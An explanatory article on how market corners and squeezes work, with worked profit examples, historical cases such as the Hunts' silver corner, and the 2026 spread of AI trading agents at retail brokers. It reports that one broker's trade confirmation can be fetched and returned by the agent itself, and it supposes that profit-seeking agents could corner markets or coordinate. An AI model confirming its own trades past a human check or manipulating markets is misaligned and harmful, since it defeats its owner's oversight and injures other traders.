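# Could AI trading agents corner a market, and would manipulation law catch them?

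## Corners, squeezes and AI trading agents: the background

A trader corners a market by controlling so much of a good or security, and of the contracts promising it, that those who owe it must settle on the trader's terms. Traders have tried this with grain, metals, company shares and government bonds, and the United States has a futures regulator partly to stop them. An AI trading agent is software that chooses and places its own trades towards a goal, using a learned policy or a language model. Until recently, such agents mostly ran inside trading firms. In 2026, several brokers and crypto exchanges began letting ordinary customers connect agents to their accounts, and members of the US Congress began asking who is responsible for the trades.

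### A futures market in miniature

Many corners depend on futures contracts. A futures contract binds two parties to trade an asset on a later date at a price they fix now, on standard terms (Fastmarkets, *Commodity futures contracts*). A hypothetical coffee contract, for example, might cover 10 tonnes of one grade, for delivery in March from approved warehouses in one port, at today's price of $4,000 a tonne. A roaster who wants coffee in March buys one contract and is then long, meaning she has a contract to receive the coffee. The dealer who sells it to her is short, and must either deliver 10 tonnes in March or buy the contract back before then.

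Neither of them pays $40,000 today. Each posts perhaps $4,000 of collateral, called margin, and the exchange's clearing house moves gains and losses between them every day. If the price rises to $4,300 a tonne, the roaster has gained $3,000 and the dealer has $1,000 of his margin left. His broker requires more than that, so he must add money or the broker will buy back the contract at the new price. Margin lets a trader control ten times as much coffee as his cash would buy, but it also means a rising price can force a short out of the market long before March.

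Suppose traders have 500 of these contracts outstanding, a number called the open interest. Sellers have therefore promised to deliver 5,000 tonnes of coffee. The deliverable supply, the amount that can reach those warehouses in the right grade by March at normal prices, is only 2,000 tonnes. Such a gap is common, because most people who trade coffee futures don't want the coffee itself and close their positions by making the opposite trade before delivery starts.

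The gap becomes dangerous when one trader won't close out her position. Say she is long 300 contracts, which entitle her to 3,000 tonnes, and has also bought 1,500 of the 2,000 tonnes in the warehouses. The shorts can find at most 500 tonnes elsewhere. For the rest, they must buy coffee from her or buy back contracts from her, and she can set the price. This is a corner, though whether she profits depends on what she can sell the coffee for afterwards.

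Some contracts are settled in cash instead of by delivery. On the last trading day, the loser pays the winner the difference in value. Barchart's *Futures Glossary* associates cash settlement mainly with index contracts. A short in a cash-settled coffee contract owes money rather than coffee, so a trader who buys up the coffee in warehouses gains no direct power over him.

### What a corner is not

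Suppose the trader doesn't own the 1,500 tonnes, but a dock strike keeps new coffee out of the port. She controls none of the supply, yet she can still charge the shorts a high price to get out of their contracts. This is a squeeze, a price rise forced on traders who owe an asset and cannot get it cheaply, whether or not anyone fully controls the supply. RJO Futures' *Short Squeeze* similarly describes a lack of supplies that tends to make sellers buy back their contracts instead of delivering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, uses the milder word "congestion" for a market in which shorts can buy back their contracts only at sharply higher prices. Every corner involves a squeeze, but a squeeze can happen without anyone planning it, which matters when software does the trading.

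A crowd can also cause a short squeeze. In January 2021, large numbers of small investors, many of them encouraging each other in an online forum, bought shares in the video-game retailer GameStop, and hedge funds that had sold the shares short bought them back at heavy losses. No single buyer held enough of the company to dictate the price, so this was not a corner.

Spoofing and benchmark manipulation often come up alongside corners, but neither requires a shortage. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't there. The US statute, as quoted by Husch Blackwell lawyers on LexBlog, defines it by the "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Benchmark manipulation means trading in order to move a published reference price on which other contracts pay out. If the coffee contract settled in cash against the average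 price in the last half hour of trading, a trader with a large long position could buy heavily then, overpay a little on those purchases and collect more on the long position. Spoofing can be over in seconds and costs little if it works, whereas a corner ties up a great deal of money, often for weeks. Evidence that an agent can spoof is therefore weak evidence that it can corner a market.

### Three kinds of trading software

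The oldest kind of trading program follows fixed rules, such as selling if the price drops below a certain level or splitting a large order into equal pieces across the day. The program may be fast and complicated, but every response comes from a rule that a programmer wrote. Programs like this have traded for decades, and they fall outside the definition of an AI trading agent given above.

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward, without telling it how to earn the reward. The designer picks the reward, typically the change in the account's value after trading costs, and supplies a market to practise in, which may be a simulation. The software tries orders, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that scored well. The result is a policy, a function that takes the state of the market and the software's own holdings and returns an order. The policy's strategy may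 be one that no person thought of. It might be a sensible way to hide a large purchase from other traders, or a strategy that a compliance officer would have forbidden.

The third kind, which reached the public in 2026, is a language model with access to an account. Most brokers connect the two through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, first developed by the AI company Anthropic, that lets a model use outside services. The broker's server offers a list of tools, such as fetching a quote, listing positions or placing an order. The model reads the customer's instruction, calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step. The retail broker Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives sample instructions that leave very different amounts of discretion to the model. One is to buy $100 of a given stock whenever it falls 2% in a day, which is a fixed rule in plain English.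 Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves the model to choose the stocks within the customer's theme.

In *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, the broker reviewer Jessica Inskip (2026) describes a test in which she chose the bet and Anthropic's model Claude chose the expiry date and price. She expected USO, an oil fund then trading at $127.66, to reach $140 within two weeks, and asked Claude to build a pair of options that would profit if it did. Claude compared two expiry dates, picked the later one, set a limit price of $2.80 and drafted the order for her to submit. Part of its reasoning was backwards, because it treated the extra week as an advantage with no downside. If the fund had hit her target just before the earlier expiry, the later pair would have been worth roughly $6.30, against $8.30 for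 the earlier.

People also build their own trading agents. Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania who trained an agent on his trading instincts. In its first week, the agent did not buy into a jump in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, a trade that would have cost him an estimated $10,000.

### Who offers agents, and how much they may do

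Seven of the 14 brokers that Inskip tests now run their own MCP server, and all seven launched it in 2026. TradeStation's came first, in January. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the next launches: Public on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May, the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June. Robinhood's service began with shares only, and the company promised to add options, crypto, event contracts (which pay out on whether something happens) and futures later (Robinhood, 2026). On 29 September it announced agents built into its own app, for customers who had never connected an outside agent.

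Robinhood (2026) counted more than 150,000 customers with agent accounts by late September, and said agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported these uses as transactions, but a use can be a price lookup rather than a trade. Roberts also wrote that roughly 29 million customers would get the built-in agents, but on 2 November Inskip found that Robinhood was still rolling them out.

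An agent's freedom depends on the broker and the customer's settings. Inskip recorded these terms at six brokers in early November; the last row is based on Coinbase's June launch announcement.

| Firm | What agents can trade | Who places the order | Limits on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Stocks and equity options, when the agent acts alone | The client by default; the agent for clients who qualify | Cash in a separate partition, up to a ceiling set by the broker |
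| Robinhood | Stocks (no short selling), options, crypto | Customer or agent, depending on a setting | Whatever the customer puts in the agent's account |
| Webull | Stocks, options, futures, crypto, event contracts | Customer through Webull's server; agent through software on the customer's computer | On the local server, a preset $10,000 and 1,000 shares an order |
| Public | Stocks, options, bonds, crypto, event contracts | Under its Agentic Brokerage service, the agent, once the customer approves a strategy | No cap that the customer can set |
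| tastytrade | Stocks, options, futures, crypto | Agent, after a dry run of the same order | A preset $50,000 of buying power an order |
| TradeStation | Includes options and futures | Customer | No published cap |
| Coinbase | Crypto and crypto derivatives | Agent, within the customer's permissions | Separate portfolio or main account; size limits still to come |

The safeguards vary, and some are weaker than they sound. tastytrade tells customers that the account owner must confirm every trade. Inskip found that the confirmation is a code the agent itself obtains and returns, so an unattended agent can confirm its own trades. Robinhood turns approvals on by default for its built-in agents and off by default for outside agents that customers connect. Interactive Brokers is stricter. Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced autonomous trading on 21 October for eligible clients only, and according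 to Inskip it rules out borrowing, short selling and penny stocks. Before an agent may act alone, the client must also have approved at least ten of its drafted trades over two weeks. Yet Interactive Brokers warns on its *AI Hub* that a customer who hands an account to an agent working through a web browser gives it full control, with no limits.

None of this would let one customer's agent corner a large market. Even in the toy coffee market, the 1,500 tonnes in the warehouses cost $6 million. Far less money can have a large effect on shares in very small companies, so shutting agents out of penny stocks looks like a sensible precaution. Large trading firms are not bound by a retail broker's order caps. Roberts also raises the possibility that many customers' agents could confer and move into or out of an asset together, though this remains hypothetical.

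### What Congress asked

On 23 June 2026 Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led a letter to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Seven members' names appear on the letter, and the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) lists an eighth, Brittany Pettersen. The members were concerned about a gap in responsibility. In *Put institutional power to work*, for example, Robinhood says that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents that customers connect, and that customers bear all the risk of the orders. The members wrote that the AI developers have so far worked largely outside securities regulation.

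Foster and Sherman (2026) and their colleagues sent Atkins 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. Several bear on manipulation. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, what analysis it had done of whether particular models can comply with the law, including manipulation law, and whether agents with similar training data or goals could contribute to herding or manipulation. Other questions covered the liability of AI developers, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needs to legislate. No public reply had appeared by 13 August, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

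The members were thinking mainly of small investors and crowds of agents, and they wrote to the securities regulator. The coffee corner would fall under the CFTC, and agents at Webull, tastytrade and TradeStation can already trade futures. Two questions remain. The first is whether one or more AI agents could meet the requirements of a corner, which are enough capital, knowledge of who is short, coordination between accounts and a profitable way out. The second is whether the law could attribute such a corner to anybody and stop it, since rules against manipulation depend on a person's state of mind and the agent's owner may have asked only for a good return.

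## How a corner makes money, and when it fails

The coffee trader in the toy market could charge the shorts whatever she liked, but she would be left with a warehouse full of coffee that hardly anyone wanted. Her corner makes money only if she collects more from the shorts than she loses on the coffee. Economists have modeled when corners succeed and when they fail.

### From a large position to a high price

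Near expiry, a trader who is short will either deliver or buy back his contracts, whichever is cheaper, so he won't pay more to buy them back than delivery would cost. Craig Pirrong bases his account of corners on this limit in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (2017).

As long as the shorts can find goods at the normal price, they won't pay more than that to buy back their contracts, so even a very large long has no power over them. She gains power only when she demands more than the deliverable supply. The shorts must then bring goods in from elsewhere, starting with those cheapest to move, and outbid the people who would have used them there. Each extra unit costs more than the one before, and the cost of the final unit sets the price at which the remaining shorts will buy back their contracts.

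A corner works only if goods are hard to move. According to Pirrong (1993), *Manipulation of the Commodity Futures Market Delivery Process*, manipulation is most likely where transport and transaction costs make it uneconomic to return surplus deliveries to their original owners. Other bottlenecks can also make a corner possible. Silver is cheap to ship relative to its value, but a silver corner succeeded in 1998 because London could not assay enough metal in time.

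The long now sells some of her contracts at the raised price and accepts delivery on the rest. She loses money on the deliveries, because she will have to resell the goods for less than the contracts would have fetched. But the deliveries raise the shorts' costs, and with them the price of the contracts she is selling. She has to accept enough deliveries to move the price while keeping enough contracts to sell. A small long can't move the price this way, so he has no reason to take delivery. He profits from the squeeze by selling his contracts at the raised price, without the large long's losses on deliveries.

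She also has to keep the delivered goods off the market until she has sold her last contract, because otherwise the shorts could buy the same goods and deliver them again. This is why nobody can corner electricity with contracts alone. Electricity costs too much to store, so a trader who owns no power stations has to immediately resell whatever she receives, which lowers the price.

After the squeeze, there are too many goods at the delivery location and the price there falls, often below what it would have been without the corner. The difference is the resale loss. Traders call getting rid of the stock "burying the corpse". When soybeans were the target in Chicago in 1989, some barges carried beans up the Illinois River for delivery while others loaded beans in Chicago to carry them back down.

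### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, as an illustration. The supply curve has the same straight-line form as in Pirrong (2007), in *Cornered*.

The deliverable supply of some good is 10 million units at $10 each. Beyond that, the cost of the last unit rises by $0.50 with every further million, so a 12-millionth unit costs the shorts $11. Delivered goods resell at $9.50 once the squeeze is over. A trader has already bought X million contracts, each for one unit, at $10. She takes delivery on Q million of them, where Q is more than 10, and sells the rest back to the shorts. Her profit in millions of dollars is:

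(X − Q) × 0.5 × (Q − 10) − 0.5 × Q

The first part is the number of contracts she sells multiplied by the rise in price, and the second is her resale loss of $0.50 a unit. Taking one more unit raises the price of every contract she still has to sell, but leaves her one fewer to sell and adds to the resale loss. These effects balance when Q = (X + 9) / 2.

With 30 million contracts, she profits most by taking delivery of 19.5 million units. Delivering the last unit costs the shorts $14.75, so she sells her other 10.5 million contracts at a gain of $4.75 each, or $49.9 million in total. She loses $9.75 million reselling the delivered units, which leaves a profit of about $40 million. She needs $195 million to pay for the units.

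| Contracts held (millions) | Best deliveries (millions) | Price the shorts pay | Cash needed for delivery | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | $11.00 | $120m | −$3m |
| 17.3 | 13.2 | $11.58 | $132m | about zero |
| 20 | 14.5 | $12.25 | $145m | $5m |
| 30 | 19.5 | $14.75 | $195m | $40m |
| 40 | 24.5 | $17.25 | $245m | $100m |

She profits only if she holds more than about 17.3 million contracts, or 1.7 times the deliverable supply. With 15 million contracts, she could demand delivery of 1.5 times as much as the shorts can easily find, but she would still lose money by squeezing them. Above the threshold, profit grows much faster than the position. Doubling the position from 20 to 40 million contracts raises the profit almost twentyfold, because she sells more contracts and gets a higher price for each.

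The shorts lose far more than the cornerer gains. If they own none of the goods and have to pay $14.75 for every unit, they are $142.5 million worse off on 30 million contracts. She gets less than $50 million of that, and the rest goes to the people who happened to own the goods and to the cost of moving them.

Settling the contracts in cash would not necessarily protect the shorts. Suppose the contract pays out according to the market price of the same good. The trader can then buy 19.5 million units in the ordinary market, pushing the price to $14.75. She collects $4.75 on each of her 30 million contracts, or $142.5 million, and loses $5.25 on each unit she bought, or $102.4 million. Her profit is the same $40 million, because her buying raises the price that determines how much the shorts owe.

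Pirrong (2001) showed in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* that for any cash-settled contract, one can design a contract with delivery that is harder for a trader with a large long position to corner. If shorts may deliver in several cities, they will buy wherever supply is most plentiful, whereas a long in a cash-settled contract can buy wherever it is scarcest. However, the same design makes it easier for a trader with a large short position to push prices down.

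### What can go wrong

The example fixes the resale price at $9.50 however many units the trader sells, but in Pirrong's 2007 model the price falls with every unit sold. If it fell by $0.25 for each million units delivered beyond the first 10 million, the trader with 30 million contracts would do best to take delivery of only 15 million units, and her profit would drop from $40 million to less than $19 million.

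Pirrong's equations also imply a general threshold. The position must be more than 1 + r times the quantity that would ordinarily change hands at the delivery point, where r is how steeply the resale price falls divided by how steeply the cost of supply rises. That multiple is 1.5 in the modified example and 5 with the values Pirrong uses for his own numerical results. A position larger than deliverable supply is therefore not always large enough for a corner, and how much larger it must be depends on the market.

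Cornerers can reduce the resale loss in several ways. If a cornerer has already agreed to sell the goods elsewhere at a fixed price, a collapse in the local price doesn't affect that sale. Another may keep the goods and use them to squeeze the next month's contract, though with a crop this stops working when the new harvest arrives. In the nineteenth century, some traders who cornered ribs in Chicago cut up the ribs they received so that nobody could deliver them again, and then sold them.

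Misjudging supply is a worse problem. Suppose the trader asks $14.75, expecting 19.5 million deliveries, but the cost of extra goods rises by only $0.25 with each further million. The shorts will now deliver 29 million units, the point at which the last unit costs them $14.75. She gains $4.75 million by selling one million contracts but loses $14.5 million on resale, even if the glut doesn't push the resale price any lower. She also needs $290 million in cash instead of $195 million. If she had known the true cost of supply, she could have asked $12.25 and made about $15 million. Pirrong says this kind of error is why Joseph Leiter's wheat corner of 1898 and BP's propane corner of 2004 went wrong.

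Timing is also a problem for the cornerer. If she sells contracts well before expiry, she has less power over the remaining shorts. The shorts also have a reason to wait, because each buyback shrinks her position, which helps everyone who hasn't yet bought back. Pirrong finds that when there are many small shorts, they all hold out until the end. A large short who isn't sure how big the cornerer's position is may prefer to negotiate an early settlement, which can leave both of them better off because nobody then has to ship goods to a place that doesn't need them.

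The example has only one long, who holds 30 million contracts. If two traders held 15 million each instead, neither could profitably squeeze the shorts alone. If each took delivery of 8 million units, the price would reach $13 and each would make $17 million. But if one took no deliveries, the other would do better to give up the squeeze too.

The example's most important omission is that her own buying would raise the price. It lets her buy 30 million contracts at $10, which no real market would allow. Her $40 million profit disappears if she pays an average of $11.34 instead. If her buying pushes the price up steadily from $10, her average reaches that level when the price is about $12.68, well below the $14.75 she hopes to charge.

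### Why anyone sells to a cornerer

A cornerer gets her power from the people she is going to squeeze, the shorts who sell her the contracts, whereas a monopolist usually gets its power from a merger or a patent. If the shorts knew what was coming, they would ask $14.75 from the start. The cornerer would then make nothing on the contracts she sold back, and lose $5.25 on each of the 19.5 million units she received, a total of $102 million. An explanation of corners therefore has to include a reason the shorts sell too cheaply.

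Albert Kyle's *A Theory of Futures Market Manipulations* (1984) models how a trader can build a corner unnoticed. Hedgers, such as farmers and merchants, sell futures to protect themselves against a fall in price. One trader knows better than the rest how much the hedgers are selling, and he buys heavily when they sell a great deal. Other traders see only the combined orders, so they can't detect him from the orders or the price. He sometimes finishes with enough contracts to squeeze the market. Salant's discussion of Kyle's paper (1983, same title) suggested changing the model to cover the massive default on Maine potato contracts in May 1976. According to Pirrong, the longs in that case had leased all the railcars in which the shorts had to make delivery.

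In a 1995 model described in Pirrong's survey, the cornerer doesn't need to know who is selling. He hides among traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and he acts unpredictably, sometimes buying, sometimes selling, and sometimes ending up with too few contracts to squeeze anyone. The market maker, who quotes prices to all comers, sees only their combined orders. He raises his price somewhat whenever buying is heavy, in case a corner is under way, so ordinary buyers pay slightly more. But he can't raise it enough to make every corner unprofitable without overcharging everyone else.

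A busy market can be easier to corner than a quiet one if its deliverable supply is small, because heavy trading makes a large purchase harder to notice. In 1989, the trading company Ferruzzi built a soybean position of five times the deliverable supply while accounting for less than 1% of the trading in the July contract.

In Pirrong's 2007 model, everyone can see the large speculator's position, so the corner does not depend on secrecy. Hedgers sell to him anyway because they are willing to pay someone to take their risk. His position works as an option to corner the market. When he buys, nobody knows whether supplies at delivery will be ample or tight. If they are ample, he sells his contracts at the ordinary price. If they are tight, he squeezes, and the tighter they are, the harder he squeezes.

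Pirrong concludes from this model that corners don't require stealth. In his later survey he calls stealth necessary, but there he has in mind shorts who realise that a corner is coming. The two claims are compatible because shorts who are sure of a corner will demand the full squeeze price in advance, while shorts who think one is only possible will demand part of it, and hedgers may accept the remaining risk as a cost of insurance. The speculator in the 2007 model can corner the market without planning to, as long as he holds a large position for some ordinary reason and is willing to charge what the shorts will pay when supplies are tight. This matters for software because an agent rewarded for profit could meet both conditions.

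### Can buying and selling be enough?

Gastineau and Jarrow (1991), in *Large-Trader Impact and Market Regulation*, describe how a large trader can profit without squeezing shorts, by buying to start a price trend and then selling into it. Unlike in a corner, the trader doesn't have to pay for delivery, but selling pushes the price back down.

Robert Jarrow's *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes* (1992) examines when a trader whose orders move prices can profit from manipulation without any risk. It shows that such strategies can exist under reasonable assumptions about prices, and gives conditions that rule them out. The strategies work only if prices respond differently to buying and to selling. Pirrong objects that a definition requiring no risk is too narrow, since many real strategies that distort prices are quite risky, but this objection doesn't affect the point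 about unequal responses.

Two papers give reasons to expect such an inequality. Allen and Gale (1992) considered a speculator who knows nothing special about a company but buys its shares and sells them again. He can profit if other investors think he might know something, because they will take his buying as good news. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, argued that a purchase can be more likely than a sale to come from someone with inside knowledge. Purchases then move the price more than sales do, so a trader can sell his shares without undoing all of the rise.

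Pirrong doubts that such profits would last. If they were available, more people would buy without any private information, and traders would stop treating purchases as a sign of good news. Allen and Gorton include a version of their model in which the market maker allows for this possibility. Still, the profits depend on what other traders believe, so they could disappear as those traders learn.

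In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) ask what price impact must look like if nobody can profit from a round trip, a sequence of purchases and sales that leaves the trader with no position. They separate the permanent part of price impact, which stays in the price after a trade, from the temporary part, which affects only the trade itself.

Suppose every share bought permanently raises the price by one cent, and every share sold lowers it by one cent. A trader who buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price from $10 to $11, and selling them one at a time brings it back to $10. She pays and receives about $10.50 a share on average, so trading costs leave her with a loss. Buying or selling in larger blocks doesn't help, because the price depends only on how many shares she holds.

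Huberman and Stanzl prove that, if price impact does not change over time, the permanent part has to be linear like this. Their argument works by showing how to exploit any other kind:

- If a purchase moved the price more than a sale of the same size, a trader could buy in equal orders and then sell in equal orders. Her gains would grow with the square of the number of trades and her costs more slowly, so with enough trades she would come out ahead. If sales had the greater effect, she could sell first and buy back afterwards.
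- If the impact jumped at a certain order size, she could buy in orders just above that size and sell in orders at it.
- If one order for ten shares moved the price more than ten orders for one share, she could buy in tens and sell in ones. If it moved the price less, she could do the opposite.

This shows that the permanent impact a trader expects must be linear. If other people's orders follow a bell curve, the actual permanent impact must be linear too. Temporary impact can take complicated shapes without creating an opportunity for profit, as long as it is the same size for buying and selling and the total immediate impact is at least half the permanent impact.

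The theorem can fail when a market becomes easier to trade in over time. In Huberman and Stanzl's example, the price starts at $10, the first two trades each move it by $1 a unit, and the third doesn't move it at all. A trader who buys one unit at $11 and another at $12 can sell both at $12 and make $1. Real price impact also may not be linear. Huberman and Stanzl point out that several published estimates of price impact, taken literally, would make manipulation profitable, though they suspect that some confuse temporary with permanent effects. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) found in simulations that round trips become profitable again once permanent impact is non-linear (*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*).

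Nicolai and Risteska (2025) show in *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* that a market can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still be open to manipulation if price movements force some investors to buy or sell, for example through margin requirements or risk limits. They distinguish this kind of manipulation from corners and squeezes, but a corner also depends on some people being obliged to trade.

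While the cornerer is building her position, she buys from people who are free to refuse, and her orders move the price. At expiry she sells to shorts who owe her goods, and the price they pay depends on what delivery would cost them. By then she doesn't need to hide, and she has no reason to expect her own selling to undo the rise in price, as it would in a round trip. The asymmetry that Jarrow's analysis requires comes from the contract itself. A trading agent practising in a simulated market with price impact but no delivery obligations might learn to exploit round trips, if the impact allowed them, but it could not learn to corner that market, because nobody would have to deliver anything.

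## Capital: how much money a corner takes

The cornerer in the worked example needed $195 million to pay for her deliveries, and the example assumed she had it. The Texas oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother Herbert had billions, but when they tried to buy up silver in 1979 and 1980, they ran out of cash within ten weeks of the price peak. The SEC staff report *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982) traces where their money came from and where it went.

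### The Hunts and silver

The brothers decided in the early 1970s that silver was too cheap at about $2 an ounce. By 1974 they had about 50 million ounces and the price had passed $6, but it fell back when Mexico sold 55 million ounces. In the summer of 1979 they began buying much more, partly through a Bermuda company in which two Saudi investors held half the votes. Between the end of July and the start of January, the brothers and the company increased their combined holdings from about 123 million ounces to 195 million. By one estimate that total was 15% of the world's silver stocks, and it was more than American industry used in 1979.

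About half of the silver was in futures contracts, so the Hunts had paid only a deposit on it. At the end of December, $30,000 of margin held a contract for 5,000 ounces of silver worth more than $170,000. The rising price helped pay for the rest. Silver rose from less than $10 an ounce before August to $34.45 by the end of December, and peaked at more than $50 on 17 January 1980. Because exchanges pay out futures gains in cash every day, each dollar rise in the price brought the Hunts about $97 million, and by the end of 1979 they had received around $1.4 billion this way. They had also borrowed against their bullion, and on 17 January they owed lenders $522 million on a position with an apparent value of more than $9.8 billion.

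Comex in New York and the Chicago Board of Trade then consulted the CFTC, raised margins and limited the size of positions, including some existing ones. On 21 January Comex stopped accepting silver futures orders except to close a position or to hedge. Chicago adopted a similar rule on 22 January, and silver fell by about $10 that day, to $34. Two weeks later, the Comex margin on positions as large as the Hunts' rose from $30,000 to $60,000 a contract at some brokers. The Hunts complained that some of the governors who voted for these rules worked for firms that were short of silver. A CFTC review found no proof of a conflict of interest.

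The price fell partly because of the new rules, but also because at $40 an ounce, industrial users bought less silver and its owners sold more. Much of the world's silver was in people's homes, and the high price brought it onto the market. People lined up to cash in family heirlooms and old coins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*.

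When silver prices fell, the daily payments reversed, and the Hunts had to pay back gains they had already withdrawn. They also kept taking delivery of silver when their contracts matured, which meant paying for it in full. The cornerer in the worked example would have been selling contracts to the shorts by then.

The Hunts' most damaging commitment came from a deal with one of the shorts, Phibro, a metals trader owned by Engelhard. Phibro had sold about 12,000 contracts to hedge its large stock of silver. As the price rose, the silver gained whatever the contracts lost, but Phibro had to cover the contracts' losses in cash every day, and its managers feared that they might have to find another $3 billion. In January, Phibro agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces at about $36 each, $1.04 billion in all, and took over 5,698 of their long contracts to cancel part of its short position.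 The Hunts were to pay in installments, with $434 million due on 31 March. By 27 March, the 28.5 million ounces were worth only about $308 million.

To keep going, the Hunts borrowed almost $1.2 billion more between mid-January and late March, and repaid less than $300 million. Some banks refused to lend to them. Barclays turned down a request for $100 million, partly because it would have had to take so much silver as security that selling it after a default would push down the price and leave the loan uncovered. Several banks also mentioned that the Federal Reserve had asked banks the previous October to avoid lending for speculation.

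Silver fell from $29.75 on 10 March to $10.80 on 27 March. On 17 March the Hunts told Bache, one of their two main brokers, that they had no cash for a $44 million margin call, and by 26 March they had stopped paying all six of the securities brokers that carried their silver. Yet a month later Bunker Hunt's personal assets were valued at about $2.9 billion. More than a third of that was a stake in Arctic oil licenses, which one bank had valued at 82% less, and the rest included ranches, racehorses and rare coins. A margin call usually has to be met in cash within a day, which is too little time to sell a ranch.

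The brokers had guaranteed the Hunts' contracts, so they had to keep paying. Bache paid the clearing house $22.5 million a day on the Hunts' behalf until Comex agreed to cut margins by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache. The brokers had also been slow to see the danger, because they valued the Hunts' accounts at the prices of later contracts, which exchange rules let fall by only $1 a day. Valued at the price for immediate delivery, the accounts at four of the six brokers were already in deficit on 14 March.

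Apart from margin calls, the family and its companies owed about $1.75 billion on silver when they defaulted. They survived because their oil company, Placid Oil, backed a $1.1 billion bank loan and because Engelhard accepted oil licenses and silver instead of cash. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate subcommittee that a broker's failure could have caused severe financial disturbances. Volcker (1980) also said there was evidence of an attempt to control the supply. In 1988, a New York jury found that the brothers had conspired to corner the market.

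### Fourteen American corners

Volcker told the senators that "history is replete with efforts at 'cornering' that failed". Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, counted 14 corners between 1863 and 1980 and classed ten as successful. Twelve were in company shares, one was in gold and one was the Hunts' corner in silver. They took the corners from a published chronology of the stock market and dropped any that other histories did not confirm. Chroniclers tend to record spectacular events and miss attempts that nobody noticed, so a cornerer's real chance of success was probably lower than ten in 14.

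| | Before the corner | Ten days before, and the day itself | Ten days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily return | 0.4% | 3.3% | −2.9% |
| Volatility of daily returns | 2.9% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Gap between the day's high and low prices | 2.9% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Northern Pacific shares traded per day | 37,645 | 119,263 | 980 |

The first three rows are averages across the cases with data. The last row covers a single railroad in 1901, when two groups fighting for control of it bought so many shares that they unintentionally cornered the short sellers. The price reached $1,000 before the two sides let the shorts settle at $150. Almost nobody traded the shares afterwards, and a cornerer left with a large holding would have faced a falling price and very few buyers.

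Allen and colleagues also tested for trading on private information before each corner, which should make price moves on days of heavy trading tend to continue the next day. They found this pattern in 12 of the 13 cases they could test. It was statistically significant in only four, but clearly significant when they pooled the cases. The published version of the paper (Allen, Litov and Mei 2006) added a model showing that corners can arise even when everyone behaves rationally.

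The case histories mention only a few sums of money. In 1864 Cornelius Vanderbilt and his allies raised $5 million in cash to corner the Harlem Railroad, whose shares were worth $11.9 million in total. He already owned a large part of the company from an earlier corner. By the end of April his group had bought 137,000 shares, although only 110,000 existed, because short sellers had sold shares they didn't own. The shorts settled at $285 a share. Vanderbilt reportedly wanted to charge $1,000 but gave up the idea when he learned that it would bankrupt almost every broker on Wall Street. A cornerer can collect only what the shorts and their brokers are able to pay.

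In three of the four failed corners, somebody found more supply. In 1868 Vanderbilt spent $7 million on shares in the Erie Railroad, but Daniel Drew, a director, converted a hidden issue of bonds into new shares and sold them. A year later, the financier Jay Gould built a $50 million position in gold when only about $20 million was in circulation, but the government had another $75 million and sold some. When Drew tried to corner Erie in 1872, Gould had the shares he owed. The Hunts' failure is the only one of the four in which a shortage of cash clearly decided the outcome.

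In this study, a corner succeeds if the manipulator controls almost all the shares available for trading and dictates the settlement price. That doesn't guarantee a profit. Allan Ryan borrowed heavily to corner the carmaker Stutz in 1920. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading, and the short sellers paid him $550 a share. But he still had his debts and many Stutz shares that he couldn't sell for close to that price, and he went bankrupt in 1922.

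### Onions and propane

Cornering a smaller market takes much less money. In the autumn of 1955 Vincent Kosuga, an onion farmer from New York State, and Sam Siegel, a produce dealer in Chicago, bought onions and onion futures until they controlled about 98% of the onions in Chicago and had about 30 million pounds in storage. At the August price of $2.75 for a 50-pound bag, that stock was worth $1.65 million, or around $20 million in today's money.

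Kosuga and Siegel's onions were starting to rot, and they should have lost heavily reselling them. They told growers that they would flood the market unless the growers bought some of the stock, then sold onion futures short and flooded the market anyway. By March 1956 a bag of onions cost 10 cents, and they had made money from the kind of price collapse that normally causes a cornerer's losses. Congress banned onion futures in 1958, and the ban is still in force.

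BP's propane corner of February 2004 was larger, but still tiny compared with the Hunts' position. The contracts called for propane in a single network of storage caverns and pipeline from Mont Belvieu, Texas, to the Northeast, so the deliverable supply was only what that network held at the time. BP's traders owned nearly half of it at the start of February. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2006) describes what they did next.

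The traders began buying heavily on 9 February. By 26 February BP had the right to more than 5.1 million barrels, while the network held about 4.3 million. At 70 cents a gallon, roughly the middle of the month's prices, BP's barrels would have cost about $150 million. The price had been below 64 cents on 4 February, and on 27 February some buyers paid 94 cents. That day a BP trader sold propane through a broker in lots of 25,000 barrels, raising the price by half a cent after each sale.

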